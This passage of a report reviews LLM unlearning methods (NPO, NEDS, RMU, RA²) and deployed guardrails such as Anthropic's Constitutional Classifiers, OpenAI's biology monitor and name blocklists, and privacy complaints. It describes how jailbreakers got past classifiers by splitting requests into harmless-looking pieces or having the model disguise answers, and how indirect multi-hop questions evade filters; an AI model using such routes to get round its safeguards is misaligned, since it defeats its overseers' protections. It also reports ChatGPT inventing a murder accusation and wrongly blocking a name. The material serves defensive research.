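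ln(1 + *r*ᵝ) − λ Σ *w*ₙ ln *p*ₙ

The first term is NPO's loss, where *r* is the probability of the forbidden answer divided by its original probability. The loss falls from 0.69 towards 0 as the model forgets. In the second term, *p*ₙ is the probability of the correct answer about neighbour *n*, and *w*ₙ is that neighbour's weight. This term grows when the model starts to forget neighbouring facts, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first.

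The table uses the same scores as the earlier *GONE* results, so higher is better in every column.

| Model and defence | Reversed | Multi-hop | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama, NEDS | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral, none | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral, NEDS | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

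On Llama, NEDS stopped far more leakage through reasoning than NPO did, with no refusals. On Mistral, the two methods worked equally well on multi-hop questions, and NPO worked better on reversed ones.

The perfect multi-hop score is unlikely to reflect forgetting, because even a model that had forgotten the facts should guess some of the countries, cities and languages correctly. In a separate measurement on Llama, the average probability of the correct words in multi-hop answers fell only from 0.88 to 0.75, so the model had apparently stopped writing answers to which it still assigned high probability.

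In another test, Dahal and colleagues replaced some neighbours with random entities to see whether the method depended on choosing them well. The multi-hop score was 0.223 with the proper neighbours, far below the 1.000 in the main results, and rose to 0.355 when 80% of them were replaced. They suggest that weaker protection of the neighbours let forgetting spread along chains of facts. If so, preserving the neighbours also preserves some of the chains that lead to the target.

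NEDS also did much more damage on *RWKU*, the test with famous people. Accuracy on the facts to forget fell from 79.6% to 50.9%, the largest drop of any method compared, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7% to 57.7%, while NPO kept it at 86.7%. For this run, the team used general-ability questions rather than neighbouring facts as the material to keep, which may explain some of the loss.

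### Holes in harmless knowledge

Standard tests can miss this kind of damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions, unrelated to what the model was supposed to forget, that it answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards.

The researchers searched in two stages. They first took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The second model received the highest reward when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish, and a smaller bonus for variety. They kept only questions that earned the highest reward, then removed invalid questions, those that overlapped with the forget set, and many near-duplicates.

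The table shows the percentage of questions on which a judge model gave each unlearned model the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, before and after unlearning. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers.

| Unlearning method | Keyword questions | Questions found by the trained search | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
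| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The paper's headline figure, 98.7% for RMU, represents 74 of 75 questions, including one about how virology relates to other sciences. The search selected those questions because the model failed them, so the figure shows that the search worked, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter such a failure. The keyword questions are a fairer sample because their author had no feedback from the unlearned model. RMU still failed badly on nearly half of them, while its general knowledge score fell by only about one point.

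Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the model unlearned with LLMU by training it on the holes they had found. This restored its answers to the keyword questions, but also raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 10% or 90%, depending on the training method. When they searched again, they found more holes.

Another trial added the holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. Harmful answers stayed at 0%, but after each of three rounds, 87% to 95% of the questions from a new search still received the lowest score.

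### Protecting harmless questions near the target

Some of this loss does nothing to protect the restricted knowledge. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (*RA²*, 2026) asked a model unlearned with RMU which pigment makes plants green. It correctly answered chlorophyll, but it produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

RMU pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction. RA² instead moves them towards activations the model produces on harmless text, which its later layers can still use. It stores 5,000 typical activations from harmless text as reference points. For each token of hazardous text, training pulls the activations towards the three nearest reference points while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

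Ling and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with harmless questions that contained a forbidden term or followed a hazardous question. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Defence | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | With a forbidden term | After a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
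| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

The three methods have almost the same results in the first two columns, but RA² kept much more ability than the other two when harmless and hazardous material appeared together. It still lost about a quarter of its accuracy after a hazardous question. Training RA² took about five minutes, compared with a minute and a half for RMU.

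When the researchers instead pushed activations away from the reference points, scores on hazardous biology and general knowledge stayed about the same, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell to 24.0%. Pulling activations toward those points more weakly kept that accuracy at 54.4%, but the model retained nearly all its hazardous knowledge.

The advantage was smaller on MUSE-Books, where RA² retained 55.4% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 53.2% for RMU and 56.8% for RMU-LAT. The main tests also paired hazardous text with unrelated harmless questions, rather than asking about harmless facts from which someone could infer the target.

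### Why closing more routes costs more

Those facts are the hardest to protect, because a fact can be harmless in itself and still be a premise for inferring the target. If a target can be inferred in *m* ways that share no facts, a defence must withhold at least one fact from each, so at least *m* in total. Each withheld fact is the answer to a harmless question, and may be needed to answer others. Withholding the fact that Stephen King created Jack Torrance helps to hide who wrote *The Shining*, but it denies an answer to a reader who only wants to know about the character.

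A defence can withhold fewer facts when many routes to the restricted answer pass through one fact, or when there are few routes. Protecting a private person about whom the model knows little may therefore require withholding fewer facts than protecting a famous author. Without a complete list of the routes, though, a developer has to withhold facts that may or may not be premises, and a more cautious defence will withhold more of them.

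None of these trials shows that a defence can prevent multi-hop leakage without also losing harmless facts that could help someone infer the target. NEDS on Mistral comes closest, with almost no multi-hop leakage and a higher score on facts to keep. But *GONE* chooses those facts so that they cannot help anyone infer the target, so a defence could score well even if it lost every harmless premise. ALU and ICCU rarely refused unrelated questions, which is useful in practice but doesn't show whether they preserve those premises.

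A fair trial would use several kinds of reasoning and measure, for the same targets, how much restricted knowledge leaks and how much nearby harmless knowledge remains. Qian and colleagues found that a defence that works on chains of reasoning does not necessarily work on other structures, such as elimination. Better methods can reduce unnecessary damage to harmless knowledge, as RA² did for questions like the one about chlorophyll, but they cannot keep every premise available and also prevent someone from drawing the conclusion.

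## Blocking and removal in deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on guardrails in their products. Both companies run classifiers on conversations about hazardous biology, and OpenAI keeps a list of personal details that ChatGPT must not output. OpenAI also masks personal data before training, but it has told regulators that it can't remove such data from a finished model.

### Classifiers for hazardous biology

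Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what its Claude models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for questions and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions.

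In later testing, some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and others had the model disguise its answer. The classifiers missed these attacks partly because each checked only the question or only the answer. A new classifier that checks both together more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased computation by 50%.

Anthropic reduced the compute needed by checking exchanges in two stages. A linear probe, which reads activations the model has already computed, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. If the second check used half as much compute as producing the answer, but only one exchange in 100 reached it, it would add 0.5% to the average compute per exchange. The probe can raise more false alarms without annoying users, because it passes exchanges on instead of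 refusing them.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the second version, acknowledges that the first version's costs and refusals made it less practical to deploy. Anthropic says wrongful refusals fell by 87%, but the two rates come from different traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only about 19 extra refusals. The second version's rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement is probably real, because even if the earlier rate had been half as high, refusals would have fallen by almost three-quarters.

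Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the second version over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. This rate of discovery doesn't indicate how often the vulnerability would work for someone who knew about it. Some jailbreaks also made the model much less capable, lowering its accuracy on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

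OpenAI added a similar monitor to o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025. In tests, it blocked 98.7% of risky prompts about biological and chemical threats, according to Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*. Testers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations to help train the monitor. If the test prompts resembled those conversations, the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar wording. The block rate also doesn't measure how many harmless questions the monitor stopped.

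Figures like Anthropic's are useful because they come from real traffic and long attacks by people, and they show that a filter can run at scale for little money. They don't measure what a user could learn from a series of harmless questions. Anthropic's summary gives no results for questions spread over several conversations, where no single exchange has to look suspicious. Developers seldom publish such tests, and OpenAI explains in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the safeguards handle indirect questions.

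### Personal data at OpenAI

OpenAI told four Canadian privacy regulators, which investigated ChatGPT together, that before training a model it now uses a tool to find and mask details such as names and phone numbers in web pages, licensed data and users' conversations. It keeps the unmasked originals. Masked text may still describe a person's job, town and family, so a model could still learn facts that identify someone.

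OpenAI does not use unlearning to meet deletion requests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that the company told regulators "reverse-training" a model is not currently feasible. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one document spreads across billions of weights, and the company has no record of which documents changed which weights.

This hinders exact unlearning but not approximate methods such as NPO, though those often leave the knowledge recoverable. OpenAI did tell the regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct a false statement about someone. That changes the weights, but the aim is to replace an answer rather than remove knowledge. OpenAI's account covers only its own models, and other developers may have chosen differently.

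When OpenAI can't correct a statement, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters then check users' questions and ChatGPT's answers for those details. For deletion requests, OpenAI also promises to filter the details out of future training data. It may refuse requests from public figures, by which it generally means people with a Wikipedia page.

OpenAI acts only when it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking. The regulators found that this will often be impossible, such as when several people share a name. The blocklist therefore protects people with distinctive details better than people with common names.

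### Models with downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's guardrails, while removal from the weights carries over to every copy. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's blocklist are separate from the weights, and so is Anthropic's probe, even though it reads the model's activations.

In its newest way of handling correction requests, OpenAI can prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information about the person before answering. A downloaded model also lacks this step unless the operator adds it. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b was right only 15.5% of the time without web access, compared with 70% for GPT-4.5.

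Mistakes are also harder to fix once a model's weights are released. Anthropic could replace its classifiers after testers found weaknesses, but no developer can recall weights that people have downloaded. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, wants developers to give users updated versions after retraining, and suggests that contracts could require users to run only the updated versions, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Such a contract might work with a business, but it would do little to deter someone who wants the old version because of what it discloses.

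O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering resists further training better than safeguards added later, so a developer that plans to release a model's weights has good reason to filter hazardous material out of the training data. Developers can more easily rely on classifiers if they keep control of the model.

### The name "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not output the name "David Mayer". When someone asked who he was, it started to answer, then deleted the text and showed an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that the company had fixed the problem.

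OpenAI declined to explain why the tool had flagged this name. Some users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, but another report in the AI Incident Database found no evidence of one. ChatGPT had begun its answer before the error appeared, which suggests that an output filter interrupted it. This fits the blocklist OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators, although the company did not say the blocklist was the tool involved.

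A few other names still caused errors after the fix, including that of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance. Reporters also tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. ChatGPT output his name normally, so suing the company did not automatically put someone on the list.

The block had side effects for everyone called David Mayer, though OpenAI was able to reverse it quickly. The case does not show whether ChatGPT would have disclosed facts about any of these people if a user had described them without naming them.

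### The noyb complaints

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data-protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was impossible. OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all other information about them too.

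OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can now block individual details about a public figure while still giving accurate ones. This should reduce collateral loss, but it resembles the hypothetical filter that blocks only the statement that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*. If ChatGPT withheld someone's date of birth but gave their exact age on a known date, a user could narrow the date of birth to a 12-month range.

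The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of sons he has. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate answers about him.

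Deleting training data might not prevent this kind of error. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, so OpenAI probably had no document containing the accusation to remove. A model trained on even less information about him might still generate false claims. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may remain inside the model and that only complete retraining could guarantee its removal.

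Both complaints have moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish authority passed the first to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. By June 2025 the Irish authority was also leading the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

### Whether blocking counts as erasure

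European authorities have taken different positions on whether a person's right to erasure applies to a model's weights. Hamburg's authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data, so people's rights cannot apply to the model itself. The paper, summarized in *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024), accepts that the law applies to the output of a system built on a model. If Hamburg is right, blocking an output could be enough to satisfy an erasure request.

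The CNIL prefers retraining, which a company can do periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL wants companies to use robust output filters or similar measures, according to PPC Land. It favours general rules against producing personal data over blacklists of individuals. This makes sense because a blacklist protects only people who have complained, and the company has to keep the details they want erased.

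The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates the EU's data-protection authorities, wants companies to show evidence before claiming that a model contains no personal data. The evidence may include tests of how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data, so regulators may see test results that the public does not.

The board also lists output filters, unlearning and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the measures that can reduce harm. But this list concerns whether a company has a lawful basis for using the data, so it does not settle whether a filter satisfies an erasure request.

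Supporters of blocking argue that it protects people because what matters is what the system tells others. The IAPP opinion article *Why data subjects rights to LLM training data are not relevant* points out that deleting someone's data from a training set does not affect existing models and may not change the output of new ones. The article recommends masking personal data before training and adding safeguards that keep it out of answers.

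noyb replies that the law covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares, so hiding a false statement is not enough. Part of this dispute is legal and turns on what it means to store personal data. On the technical side, Hamburg's premise is hard to square with experiments in which models recited facts about individuals, or in which researchers recovered those facts after unlearning. But the case for blocking does not depend on that premise, and its weak point is practical, because a filter that misses indirect questions fails to protect people even in the answers.

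Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed one related complaint without answering the question. A Dutch complainant had asked OpenAI for a copy of their personal data and later objected to its use in training. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI found no trace of the person's email address in its training data and agreed to filter their verified details out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond when the Commission asked whether they were satisfied, so the Commission treated the complaint as resolved. The agreement did not require OpenAI to change any existing model.

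Canada's federal commissioner has gone further and accepted OpenAI's combination of masking and blocking as adequate for handling deletion requests. This decision is a weak guide to European law because Canadian privacy law gives people no explicit right to deletion. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta considered the overall complaint unresolved, but their objection was that OpenAI had trained its models on scraped data without valid consent.

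OpenAI also promised the Canadian regulators that it would test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young children, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. A question about a celebrity's daughter can leave out her name, so only an output filter could catch the name, and only if the blocklist already includes her.
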